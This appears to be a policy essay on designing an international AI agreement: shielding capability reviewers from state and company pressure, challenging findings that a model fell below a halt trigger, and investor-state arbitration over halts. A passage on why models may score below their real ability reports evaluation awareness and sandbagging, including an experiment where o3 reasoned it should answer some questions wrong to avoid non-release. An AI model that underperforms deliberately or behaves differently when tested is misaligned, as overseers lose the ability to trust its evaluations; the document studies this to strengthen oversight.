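The *judicial trilemma*, proposed by Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack in 2017, is a theory of why reviewers are hard to protect. Under this theory, an international court can fully have at most two of three qualities. The first is independence, meaning that judges decide on the facts and the law. The second is accountability to states, mostly through reappointment. The third is transparency, meaning that outsiders can see how each judge voted. A judge who wants a second term and whose votes are public has a reason to please whoever controls reappointment. States that want independent judges must therefore hide the votes or give up reappointment.

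Judges on the EU's Court of Justice serve renewable six-year terms, and the court publishes neither dissents nor the number of judges who disagreed. The European Court of Human Rights publishes both, but since 2010 its judges have served nine-year terms that cannot be renewed.

Like the EU court, the WTO Appellate Body had renewable terms and anonymous opinions, but these did not protect Chang. Each report named the three members who heard the appeal, and the United States held him responsible for reports he had signed jointly. This doesn't refute the trilemma, which says only that a court can have at most two of the three qualities, but it weakens the practical advice that hiding votes secures independence, at least on a panel of three.

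ICC judges, by contrast, normally serve a single nine-year term and publish their votes and dissents. Governments therefore can't threaten to deny them a second term, but the United States, which never had a vote on their appointment, has imposed a harsher penalty by placing some of them under sanctions. The trilemma concerns the rules that states write into a court's design and is of little help in dealing with a powerful state that bypasses those rules.

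Examples from Latin American courts also cast doubt on formal protections. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes an essay that cites Colombia and Venezuela, where such protections may fail if governments or criminals are determined to apply pressure. The essay also cites Costa Rica and Argentina, where courts achieved some independence despite being strongly accountable.

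### What each safeguard would stop

If Chang had served a single non-renewable term, the United States could not have blocked his reappointment. Such a term doesn't prevent dismissal, so the agreement should also allow removal only for serious misconduct established by an independent panel, as the tribunal required in Bustani's case. A single term also means that every reviewer will have to look for another job, which makes threats to their later careers more effective.

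**Unsigned opinions** protect a reviewer only if the panel is divided. If three reviewers lift a halt, an angry rival state knows that at least two of them voted for it, so if it punishes all three, at most one will have voted against. Anonymity would not have protected Prost and Bossa, whose panel was unanimous. It would also deprive the developer and the declaring body of a dissent that might explain a weakness in the test.

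Choosing reviewers by lot makes it harder for a state to prepare pressure in advance. Suppose a state has leverage over 3 people in a pool of 12. If three reviewers are drawn for each case, the panel will include at least two of those people only about 13% of the time. But under the thirty-day timetable the parties learn the names on day 1, which leaves four weeks for threats, and the state can still retaliate afterwards. The review body could keep the names secret until the ruling, but then nobody could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest.

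**Guaranteed pay and pension** stop a state from punishing reviewers through the budget only if the money is set aside in advance, since the main contributor could otherwise stop contributing. Seven reviewers at $400,000 a year for six years would cost $16.8 million, about a third of what one day of the halt costs the developer, so the parties could pay the whole sum into a fund before appointing anyone. The reviewers would still need a bank willing to pay out the money.

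Immunity from prosecution for official acts works only if governments respect it. In September 2016 Turkish police arrested Aydın Sefa Akay, a Turkish judge on the UN tribunal that was finishing the work of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals. The charges concerned his alleged links to the movement Türkiye blamed for that year's coup attempt, not his rulings. The UN said he had diplomatic immunity and the tribunal ordered his release, but a Turkish court convicted him in 2017. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2024, too late for the case he had been hearing.

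The immunity clause in an AI agreement should bind a reviewer's own state and continue after the reviewer leaves office. It should also expressly prohibit states from freezing reviewers' assets or banning their entry over official acts, because ordinary immunity from prosecution doesn't cover these sanctions. The United States and China may be reluctant to accept these terms. In November 2026 they joined Russia in a declaration that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch.

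**Payment channels outside any one state's reach** would address the financial part of sanctions. Reviewers could hold accounts in several currencies at several central banks, and the agreement would require those banks to keep the accounts open. This would work better than using commercial banks, many of which avoid people under US sanctions because they risk losing access to dollars. It would not help a reviewer who is refused a visa, however. If the model runs on machines in the United States, a reviewer who can't enter the country can't watch the re-test or inspect the tasks in a secure room there.

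A bank account would not replace American technology either. The ICC could change its office software, but reviewers of an American model would need the model itself, and probably American chips or cloud services to analyse the results. The laboratory that repeats the test might also be American. Furman's ruling protects people who speak to the ICC, but it is uncertain whether the same reasoning would protect a company paid to run tests for a sanctioned body.

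**Re-employment rights** would require a state party to give a returning reviewer a post equal to the one they left. This would protect civil servants and academics at state universities against open dismissal. A government could still stop promoting them, withhold research grants or fail to renew a security clearance. The right would also be hard to impose on private employers.

None of these safeguards would have stopped the sanctions on Prost. Independent payment channels would have made the sanctions easier to bear, and an express ban would have made them a violation that other parties could respond to. The best deterrent may be to make retaliation useless. If a reserve reviewer automatically replaced anyone who had to withdraw, and the ruling stood regardless of what later happened to the reviewers who made it, a state would gain little in the current case by retaliating, though it could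 still hope to frighten reviewers in later cases.

### A small pool of experts

Reviewers of AI tests are also vulnerable to pressure from companies. Few people are qualified, and many of them work for a developer, hope to, or need its permission to study its models. Even without a threat, an expert who knows that three or four companies offer most of the interesting jobs may hesitate to confirm a halt against one of them. Other experts work for government laboratories, and the ministers who oversee them will have a view on the case.

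Suppose 40 people have the necessary skills, and 25 of them have worked in the past five years for a leading developer or for the US or Chinese government. Excluding all 25 would leave 15 to staff the review body, its reserves and the second laboratory. The agreement could instead exclude only people with ties to the developer or states involved in each case, but some of the remaining people would have worked for the halted developer's competitors, which gain from the halt.

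The parties could pay reviewers for two years after their term and forbid them to take money from any developer during that time. This would cost $5.6 million for seven reviewers at the salary above. The salary would not attract everyone, since developers pay leading researchers far more than $400,000 a year. The agreement could also require developers to give former reviewers the same access to models as other outside researchers, so that a ruling could not end a reviewer's research career.

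Not every reviewer has to be an AI specialist. In the invented case, a judge and a statistician with no ties to the industry could follow most of the argument, though they would need a specialist to find out whether the model had memorised the leaked tasks. If the judge and the statistician decided the case and the specialists only gave written advice, the people most dependent on developers would not have to vote. The specialists could still slant their advice, so the panel should ask at least two of them, drawn by lot, to answer the same questions separately.

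## Challenging a finding that the trigger was not met

A developer under a halt has a strong reason to appeal, but if the declaring body clears a dangerous model by mistake, the developer will say nothing and carry on training. The people at risk may live in countries with no AI industry and may not know that anyone tested the model. A state that suspects a mistake may have neither the right to appeal nor the test records it would need to win. Someone must therefore have the right to challenge a negative finding, access to the evidence, and a reason to act.

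### Below the trigger, inconclusive or never tested

Suppose the agreement in the invented case allows a halt only after at least 15 successes in 20. The model's 13 are too few, so training continues. But 13 out of 20 still suggests that the model is probably above the 50% trigger, so announcing that it had passed would be misleading. The declaring body would have to see 5 or fewer successes to be as confident that a model is below the trigger as it would be, after 15 successes, that a model is above it.

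| Situation | Result in the invented case | What a challenger should have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and below the trigger | 0 to 5 successes | A fault in the test, or signs that the model can do more |
| Test inconclusive | 6 to 14 successes | Nothing more, since the score itself justifies another test |
| Never tested | No score | A reason to suspect that the model is near the trigger |

Inconclusive results would be common. Even a model with a true success rate of 40% would score in the middle band about 87% of the time. If the agreement recognised only positive and negative findings, the developer could present every inconclusive result as a clearance.

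If nobody has tested a model, there is no decision to appeal. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body "may" test models that developers have trained within the limits, but it is not required to. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, if a national agency fails to decide a case by a reasonable deadline set by WADA, WADA can appeal directly to CAS as if the agency had found no violation. An AI agreement could likewise let a state request a test and treat two weeks without a response as a negative finding that the state can challenge.

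### Why a model may score below its real ability

The simplest reason to challenge a finding that the trigger was not met is that the testing was weak. Testers may have allowed too little time or given the model poor tools. OpenAI publicised the settings that had lowered its model's score on ARC-AGI-3, but a developer that wanted a low score would have kept quiet about them.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 said that it had become more common for models to make this distinction. Recognising a test doesn't by itself lower a model's score, but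 if the model behaves differently when tested, its results are a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere.

The most worrying possibility is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, described an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 came across a document saying that the company would not release a model that did too well on a chemistry test. The model then reasoned that it should get some answers wrong. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag, but because the setting was artificial, it doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary tests.

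Sandbagging is also hard to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team prepare five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. But this sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score after such training doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

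The parties would have to decide whether a score obtained this way counts. If the trigger is meant to cover what a thief or a careless user could get out of the model with little effort, the score should count whether or not the model was sandbagging.

### Jannik Sinner

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can appeal a ruling in an athlete's favour. Jannik Sinner, an Italian tennis player, tested positive twice in March 2024 for clostebol, an anabolic steroid. He said it had entered his body when a member of his support team massaged him. The sport's integrity agency accepted this, and in August an independent tribunal found that he was not at fault. Neither the agency nor the tennis federation appealed, according to Tennis365's *Jannik Sinner ‘reaches agreement’ with WADA as suspension is confirmed*. WADA did appeal, and asked for a ban of one to two years.

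CAS planned to hear the case in April 2025, but on 15 February Sinner accepted a three-month ban and WADA withdrew its appeal. WADA agreed that he had not intended to cheat and that the clostebol had not improved his performance, as Cyprus Mail's *Sinner accepts three month doping ban after settlement with WADA* (2025) reports. WADA maintained that an athlete is responsible for the negligence of his entourage, according to CNN (2025). The integrity agency said in Tennis TourTalk's *ITIA Statement* (2025) that it had followed the Code in its original process and taken advice from WADA-accredited laboratories.

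WADA's appeal led to a ban where the tribunal had imposed none, which is some evidence that a second review was worthwhile. The ban ended three weeks before the French Open, so each side avoided the result it feared most. But because the parties settled, CAS never ruled on whether the tribunal had applied the rules correctly.

A similar settlement over an AI model could harm people who had no say in it. A rival state might drop a well-founded challenge in exchange for a trade concession, and the developer would keep training a dangerous model. Any settlement should therefore require the reviewers' approval, the reviewers should publish its terms, and another state should be able to take over an abandoned challenge.

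### The 23 Chinese swimmers

WADA can also choose not to appeal. At a national competition in Hebei province around New Year 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, in 28 of 60 tests. The China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly consumed the drug, probably in their hotel's restaurant, and had not broken the rules.

CHINADA sent its decision to WADA on 15 June 2021. WADA and the international swimming federation could appeal, but rivals who lost to these swimmers could not. WADA's scientists still had doubts about the restaurant explanation, but they thought the evidence supported it well and found no other explanation more likely. Neither body appealed, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The case became widely known only in April 2024, when The New York Times and the German broadcaster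 ARD reported it.

WADA then asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, whether it had shown bias towards China and whether its decision not to appeal had been reasonable. Cottier (2024), in *Summary Report*, found no sign of bias or interference. He had forensic experts search WADA's database to check that the file was complete. The file recorded a phone call in June 2021 in which WADA's director-general discussed the case with China's vice-minister of sport, who sat on WADA's board. The vice-minister offered to have CHINADA answer any questions, and Cottier saw nothing improper in that.

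Cottier also found WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable. To win, WADA would have needed evidence, or at least very strong indications, that contamination was improbable. He thought the chances of success were "if not nil, at the very least almost non-existent". WADA's general counsel, Ross Wenzel, who had advised it on the case as an outside lawyer in 2021, gave the same explanation in Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case*.

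Cottier also thought an appeal would have been disproportionate, because it would probably have lasted 6 to 18 months and CHINADA had never given the swimmers the rights of an accused person. This argument is weaker, because it would let a first authority make its decision harder to challenge by not holding a proper hearing.

Cottier's final report, *Investigation Report* (2024), was more critical. It describes WADA's file as a disorganised series of emails, with no formal document recording the decision or the reasons for it. Cottier called CHINADA's failure to apply certain rules of the Code regrettable, but said it did not change the outcome. He found WADA's silence about those breaches "curious", according to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*.

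CHINADA (2024) said the report made it clear that this was a case of group contamination. Dawn's *Final report clears WADA over China swimmers* quotes Travis Tygart, the head of the US anti-doping agency, as saying that the report "only validates our concerns". Shortly before the report was published, a source told ARD that some of the swimmers never learned of their positive tests, according to Sportschau's *New evidence of cover-up*.

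Cottier's findings make corruption at WADA look unlikely, but they do not settle what happened at the hotel. He said he was not taking the place of an appeal body, and no tribunal ever heard the evidence for contamination argued from both sides. WADA had also chosen Cottier and written his two questions. Much of the evidence that cleared the swimmers came from Chinese authorities, and WADA had little chance of gathering its own evidence about a hotel kitchen months later.

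A declaring body could face the same difficulty if it cleared a model because the developer explained away a high score, for instance by saying the test tasks had leaked. The developer would hold the training data that could confirm or refute this. But if the body has kept a copy of the model, reviewers can test it on new tasks instead of relying on the developer's explanation.

Anyone with the right to challenge a negative finding should have to publish written reasons when they decide not to. WADA has since started to address its own record-keeping. Its *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* recommends a proper filing system and automatic alarms in WADA's results database.

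### Alerts in Europe and inspections in the draft treaty

The EU gives a similar role to scientists. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a scientific panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

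The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the panel's 60 members, at least 31, must support an alert. If the panel needs information from a developer first, a third of the members must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. The Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it. It must give reasons for refusing a request for information, but the regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. The panel can't take the matter to anyone else under this procedure.

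The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It does not appear to have issued an alert so far, but the AI Office has acted without one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 29 August, some of them about safety and outside evaluations.

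Members of the public have fewer options. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on such a model can complain about its provider, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously, but someone who is only worried about the model has no formal way to raise the concern.

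Under Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects a hidden or underestimated model can request a challenge inspection. The inspection requires credible information and the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China can each block inspections of their own sites. Once the Council agrees, the inspected state must grant access within 24 hours, but it must also approve the inspectors, so it can still obstruct the inspection by rejecting them. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it.

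The draft also gives states unequal access to evidence. The technical body must tell the United States and China everything it learns, but it "may provide a summary" of test results to other states. The two states with the most advanced developers would therefore be best placed to spot a mistaken clearance, and each could block an inspection. Some evidence could still reach other states from inside a developer, because the draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation.

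| Route | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-doping appeal | WADA, the sport's federation and a few other bodies | Nobody, but each may choose not to appeal | For WADA, at least 21 days from receiving the complete file |
| EU qualified alert | A majority of the scientific panel | The AI Office | Two weeks for the Office to respond |
| Draft treaty inspection | Any state party | Any Council member | 24 hours for access, none for the Council |
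| Chemical weapons inspection | Any state party | Three-quarters of the Council | 12 hours to stop it |

### What should reopen a case

Anti-doping authorities keep samples and may test them again with better methods for up to ten years. The International Olympic Committee re-tested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games and caught more than 100 athletes who had passed at the time. A declaring body could likewise re-test stored copies of models, and it would have good reason to, since people keep finding ways to get better performance from old models.

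New evidence should reopen a case if it could plausibly have moved the result into a different band. Suppose a model completed 5 of 20 tasks and the declaring body cleared it. Six months later, a researcher finds a prompting method that lets the model complete three of the tasks it failed. With 8 successes, the result would have been inconclusive, so the body should test the model again using the new method and new tasks. The tasks should be new because the researcher may have tried hundreds of prompts and kept the one that happened to suit those three.

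Evidence could also come from outside the laboratory. Customers might show that the model routinely does tasks it failed in the test, or a whistleblower might show that the developer submitted a weaker version. But a higher score from a later version of the model calls for a new finding about that version and doesn't show that the original finding was wrong.

### Rules for bringing a challenge

The agreement must first specify who may challenge a finding. Rival states have the motive and the intelligence services to challenge one, but they also gain from slowing a competitor down. An independent scientific panel is more credible, though it may be too cautious or too dependent on the declaring body. It seems best to let any state party or the panel bring a challenge, and to give the panel the right to go directly to the review body. Individuals and states outside the agreement could send evidence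 to the panel, which would have to answer them.

The panel should automatically receive the full test records of every cleared model. A rival state should receive only a summary, so that it cannot use a challenge to learn a competitor's secrets. The rival state could still ask the panel to look for a particular fault.

The evidence required should depend on what the challenger wants. Reason to suspect a mistake, the standard in Article 90, would be enough for a re-test. The reviewers should need the same proof to order a halt as the declaring body would have needed. WADA had no intermediate option like a re-test in the swimmers' case, and could only try to win outright or do nothing.

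The time limit for an ordinary challenge could be 21 days, as in anti-doping, and should start only when the panel has the complete file. New evidence should be able to reopen a case for as long as anyone still uses the model or could train it further.

Training should normally continue during the challenge. If filing a challenge automatically stopped training, a rival could cost the developer $1.5 billion in 30 days without proving anything. The reviewers could still order a pause after weighing the two possible mistakes, as they would when deciding whether to lift a halt. They would have more reason to order one after 13 successes than after 5. The developer would have to preserve the disputed version during the challenge. If that version is found to have met the trigger, the halt should also apply to any later version trained from it.

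A state that brings a challenge in bad faith should pay for the re-test. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a mild rule of this kind, under which the Council considers whether a state that abused its right to an inspection should bear some of the cost. The penalty should apply only if the state knew its evidence was false or had no evidence at all. If it applied to every failed challenge, small states would rarely risk one. The draft treaty also caps inspections at 20 a year in any one state's territory, which limits harassment, but honest requests count towards the cap too.

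### Should these challenges be easier than appeals against a halt?

A mistaken clearance, like a wrongly lifted halt, may lead to irreversible harm, which is one reason to make a finding that the trigger was not met easier to challenge than a finding that it was. The developer also knows its model better than anyone and will use all its resources to fight a mistaken halt, but nobody with comparable knowledge and resources will fight a mistaken clearance. An equal right of appeal would therefore favour the developer in practice.

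A developer needs to be able to rely on a clearance at some point, and repeated challenges raise the chance of a wrongful halt. If a halt requires 15 successes in 20, a model exactly at the trigger has about a 2% chance of being wrongly halted by a single test, but about a 19% chance over ten separate tests. The risk is much smaller for models clearly below the trigger. A model with a true success rate of 40% has less than a 2% chance of a wrongful halt over ten tests. The declaring body could reduce the risk further by adding each new score to the earlier ones, under a rule fixed in advance, so that one lucky run could not cause a halt by itself.

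The United States and China might also refuse to sign an agreement that made challenges easy, because each would expect the other to challenge every clearance. They would have less to fear if a challenge led only to another test and training could continue in the meantime. If re-tests were easy to obtain but the standard of proof for a halt stayed the same, outsiders would have a realistic chance to correct a mistaken clearance, with a fairly small burden on the developer.

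## Compensation claims by investors against a halt

An appeal can end a halt, but it doesn't compensate the developer's investors for their losses. A foreign investor may be able to recover its losses through *investor-state arbitration*, in which it claims compensation from a state under an investment treaty. The investor doesn't need its own government's permission, and the arbitrators have no connection to the AI agreement. They could judge a capability finding that the review body has already upheld, or one that was never reviewed.

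### Who can bring a claim

In an investment treaty, each state promises to protect investments made by the other state's investors. Many of these treaties include a standing offer to arbitrate, which lets an investor bring a case directly (Legal 500, *Sweden's Supreme Court On MFN Clauses*, 2026). Mehranvar's *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (2026) counts over 2,600 treaties and trade agreements that allow such claims.

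The investor needs a treaty in force between its home state and the state that enforced the halt. It must own something the treaty protects, such as a data centre or shares in a developer, and show that the state broke a promise in the treaty. One common promise is not to expropriate investments without compensation. Expropriation can be indirect, where the investor keeps its property but a government measure destroys most of its value. Another common promise is "fair and equitable treatment", which tribunals generally take to rule out arbitrary decisions and serious procedural unfairness.

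A developer halted by its own government normally has no claim. Anthropic, as a US company, could not have used this route against the suspension of Fable 5. Its foreign shareholders might have had a better chance, because tribunals often let shareholders claim for the lost value of their shares. The developer itself would have to rely on domestic law. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET $12 million for making it remove Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). The court held that the forced removal went beyond regulation.

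The treaty links between the main AI states have large gaps.

| Investor from | Halt enforced by | Investor-state arbitration under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | No |
| China | United States | No |
| United States | United Kingdom, Germany, France or Japan | No |
| United States | South Korea or Singapore | Yes, under trade agreements |
| China | Germany, the Netherlands or Sweden | Yes |
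| China | United Kingdom | Yes, but mostly limited to the amount due for expropriation |

An American investor could try to get around the first gap by owning its Chinese data centre through a company in Singapore, but it would have to set this up before a dispute was foreseeable. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when Australia was already planning plain tobacco packaging, and in 2015 a tribunal rejected its claim as an abuse of rights.

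### Vattenfall, Lone Pine and Huawei

Vattenfall, an energy company owned by the Swedish state, had shares in two German nuclear power plants. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed both and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2022. Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, alleging indirect expropriation and unfair treatment, among other breaches. According to UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a UN list of cases involving Sweden or Swedish investors, the two sides settled for €1.425 billion and the case closed on 9 November 2021.

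Both plants stayed closed, and the tribunal never ruled on whether Germany had broken the treaty, although Mehranvar cites the case as an award. Germany's constitutional court had already found that the law did not adequately compensate some operators. RWE, a German operator that could not bring a treaty claim, received €880 million in the same deal. The domestic ruling may therefore have contributed as much to the payment as the arbitration did.

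In 2011 Quebec revoked permits to explore for oil and gas beneath the St Lawrence River and paid the holders nothing. Lone Pine, an American company, claimed about C$119 million from Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), arguing that the revocation had no recognisable public purpose. In November 2022 a majority of the tribunal dismissed the claim, accepting that Quebec had acted in good faith to protect the river and treating the revocation as legitimate regulation.

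Huawei's case against Sweden is closer to a dispute over AI because it concerns a security judgement about technology. In October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator prohibited bidders in its 5G auction from using Huawei equipment in the new networks and required them to remove it from older ones by 2025. Huawei began arbitration in January 2022 and claims 5.2 billion kronor, about $569 million. It alleges discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. Sweden disputes that its treaty with China protects Huawei's shares in its Swedish subsidiary, because Huawei holds them through a Dutch company, according to an order published by ICSID, the World Bank centre that administers the case.

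The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) allowed each side another 135,000 words of written argument and set 20 June 2025 as the last deadline for submissions on costs. The case has lasted long enough for a developer to train several generations of models. UNCTAD still listed it as pending in August 2026, and no award appears to have followed.

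### A newer claim over computer chips

No investor appears to have brought a treaty claim over a restriction on an AI model. The largest recent claim over technology concerns Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In late September 2025 the Dutch economy ministry used a 1952 emergency law to limit Wingtech's influence over Nexperia, saying it wanted to keep sensitive technology from moving to China. It suspended the order on 19 November, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*.

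Wingtech is demanding more than $8 billion from the Netherlands. Wolters Kluwer mentions reports that Wingtech had filed a notice of arbitration, but NL Times' *Chinese owner of Nexperia demands $8 billion from Netherlands over government takeover* describes the arbitration as a future step, so it is unclear whether a tribunal exists yet. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted in Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*, doubts that the company will get the full amount. An Amsterdam court took its own measures against Nexperia's management within days of the government's order, so the government can argue that the court caused the losses. An investor in a halted AI developer would similarly have to separate losses caused by the halt from losses with other causes, such as a rival's better model.

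### How a state could defend itself

A state's most obvious defence is that it was regulating in the public interest. If a measure is honest, non-discriminatory and serves a public purpose, tribunals often treat the investor's loss as an ordinary business risk. Ukraine recently defeated a claim for at least €22.7 million over its cuts to renewable energy tariffs. According to its justice ministry, as reported in UNN's *Ukraine wins arbitration in Stockholm on "green tariff"*, the tribunal held that the investor had no protected expectation that the rules would stay the same. An investor who put money into a developer after the AI agreement took effect could hardly claim to be surprised by the trigger, but could still object to how the state applied it.

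Some treaties also have an *essential security clause*, which exempts measures that protect a state's security. Some clauses, such as the one in the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, require a tribunal to accept the defence whenever a state invokes it. Other clauses leave the decision to the arbitrators, who may disagree. For example, after India cancelled a satellite contract in 2011, citing military needs, investors brought claims under two treaties. One tribunal held that the clause covered only the 60% of the radio spectrum that India had reserved for military use, while another rejected the defence entirely.

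Without such a clause, a state can plead *necessity* under general international law. The state must show that the measure was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that the state did not contribute to the situation. Tribunals disagreed about whether Argentina's 2001 financial crisis met this test. An AI halt might fail it if allowing training to continue under inspection would have been enough, or if the danger that triggered the halt was not yet imminent.

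The state could also argue that the AI agreement, a later treaty, obliged it to enforce the halt. Under the general rules on treaties, a later treaty prevails over an earlier, incompatible one only between states that have joined both. If the investor's home state has not joined the AI agreement, the investment treaty continues to apply in full. Even if it has joined, a tribunal may see no conflict, since a state can both enforce the halt and pay compensation. The tribunal in *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000) took this view in a case about land taken for a nature reserve, holding that an international duty to protect the environment did not reduce what Costa Rica owed the owner.

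### Money instead of a restart

Investor-state tribunals usually award money and leave the disputed measure in place. Under the ICSID Convention, national courts must enforce an award's financial obligations as they would a domestic judgment, but they don't have to enforce an order to let training resume. A developer that wants to resume training therefore can't use arbitration as a substitute for an appeal.

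To decide whether the state owes money, however, the arbitrators may have to examine the capability finding. If the investor says the finding was arbitrary, the arbitrators will ask what evidence the state had and whether it supported the conclusion. This would amount to a second review, years after the first, by lawyers who may have no technical staff. The Huawei tribunal may face this question over Sweden's security assessment. According to another order in the ICSID proceedings, the European Commission applied to make its own submission in the case. Sweden supported the application and Huawei opposed it. The award could become the best available guide to how arbitrators treat a government's technical judgement about security.

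Other tribunals have been cautious. One rejected a German investor's €90 million claim against China over an eviction and the demolition of its buildings, and said it was not a "municipal zoning" authority, according to Law360's *Tribunal Finds Jurisdiction, Rejects German Investor's 90M Euro Claim Against China* (2026).

### A German fund in the invented case

Suppose the halted developer is Chinese and a German fund owns 10% of it. The fund could bring a claim against China under the investment treaty between Germany and China. China would reply that the declaring body made the finding, but the fund has no treaty under which to bring a claim against that body. A tribunal would probably hold China responsible for a halt that it enforced on its own territory.

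If reviewers overturn the finding after 30 days, the fund's share of the $1.5 billion loss is $150 million. The fund would probably not recover this from China, because an honest mistake that an independent body corrects within a month is weak evidence of unfair treatment. If the reviewers repeat the test, find 26 successes in 40 attempts, and uphold the halt, the fund's claim is even weaker. The arbitrators would not have to follow the reviewers' ruling, but they could rely on its reasoning.

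Suppose there is no appeal. The developer shows that three tasks had leaked, the declaring body dismisses this in one sentence, and the halt goes on for a year. The fund's share of the loss is now about $1.8 billion, and the fund has a good argument that nobody properly considered the objection. It might win on fairness even if the model was above the trigger. China could then argue that a fair procedure would have led to the same halt, so the unfairness cost the fund nothing. The arbitrators would need a re-test to judge that argument, and the agreement did not provide for one.

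### Limiting claims or paying them

A *carve-out* would prohibit investor claims over halts. The trans-Pacific trade agreement set a precedent by letting each party exclude claims against its tobacco controls. A carve-out in the AI agreement would have to modify the existing investment treaties between its parties, and would not bind states outside the agreement. It should also stop investors from relying on better terms in a state's other treaties. Many treaties promise investors treatment as good as the state gives to investors from any other country. According to Legal 500, Sweden's Supreme Court held that such a clause in one of Georgia's treaties let an investor use the choice of arbitration forums in another.

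A complete carve-out would also protect a government that called an arbitrary seizure a "halt". A better rule would exclude claims only where the developer had access to an independent appeal within a fixed time. States would then have another reason to keep the review body working, since they could face claims if it could not hear appeals.

A *binding joint interpretation* is a statement by the states that are parties to an investment treaty about what the treaty means. They could declare that a halt upheld on appeal is neither expropriation nor unfair treatment. This may be quicker than amending the treaty, but only those states can do it. Tribunals may also resist an interpretation that looks like an amendment. The three NAFTA governments narrowed the meaning of fair treatment this way in 2001, and one tribunal complained that they had really changed the text.

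Any statement that an investment treaty permits a halt should say expressly that no compensation is due. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), a tribunal held that an environmental exception allowed Colombia to protect a mountain ecosystem but did not excuse it from paying compensation for a breach. Canada, the treaty's other party, had told the tribunal that no compensation was due if the exception applied. The tribunal later awarded no damages because the company had not proved its loss.

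The third option is to compensate investors from the shared fund for mistaken halts if they give up their treaty claims. If one halt a year proved mistaken after 30 days, and 20 states contributed equally, each would pay $75 million a year. The fund could pay within months, without deciding whether anyone had acted unfairly. It would have to limit payments to losses during the halt, because claims for future profits could exhaust it. Mehranvar describes a $6 billion award against Pakistan, of which $4 billion was for lost profits from a mine that had never opened and so, like a model halted during training, had no sales record.

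The limited carve-out and the fund would work well together. The carve-out would keep arbitrators from retrying a finding that independent reviewers have already examined, and the fund would pay investors who would otherwise bear the cost of the month the reviewers take.

### Whether claims deter halts or discipline them

Mehranvar argues that the threat of claims makes governments weaken or delay legitimate regulation. New Zealand postponed plain tobacco packaging while it waited for the result of Philip Morris's case against Australia, and France softened a proposed ban on fossil fuel exploration after an oil company threatened to sue. These examples show that governments take claims into account, but not how often claims change a decision, since ministries rarely publish the rules they drop. New Zealand passed its law after Australia won, and Germany completed its nuclear phase-out.

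Claims in an AI case could be large enough to worry even a rich state. If foreign investors owned half of the halted developer, their share of a year's losses would be about $9 billion, around one and a half times the award against Pakistan. A government facing such a claim might enforce a halt slowly or dispute a finding it privately accepted. A small state that hosts a foreign company's data centre would have even more reason to hesitate.

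Supporters of investor claims reply that a government should have to pay when it destroys a business without good evidence. The principle is reasonable, and a state that could face a claim might insist on written reasons and a proper hearing before it enforces a halt. But claims put pressure on the enforcing state, which may have had no influence over the test. They also come late, and they protect foreign shareholders while leaving domestic ones to the national courts. A prompt appeal would put more direct pressure on the declaring body.

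### A possible appeal against investment awards

Investment arbitration has no appeal stage that could reconcile contradictory awards like those in the Indian satellite cases. A party to an ICSID case can seek annulment on narrow grounds, such as a serious procedural failure, but it can't appeal on the ground that the arbitrators misunderstood the evidence. A working group of UNCITRAL, the UN body for international trade law, is drafting statutes for two permanent institutions, one to hear investment cases first and another to hear appeals.

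The group met in March 2026 with both the United States and China present. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group III (Investor-State Dispute Settlement Reform)* (2026) records that delegates had not yet settled basic questions, including the grounds for appeal and how to choose the members. The discussions did not commit any government to joining either institution. Some delegates worried about judicial overreach, as the United States does at the WTO.

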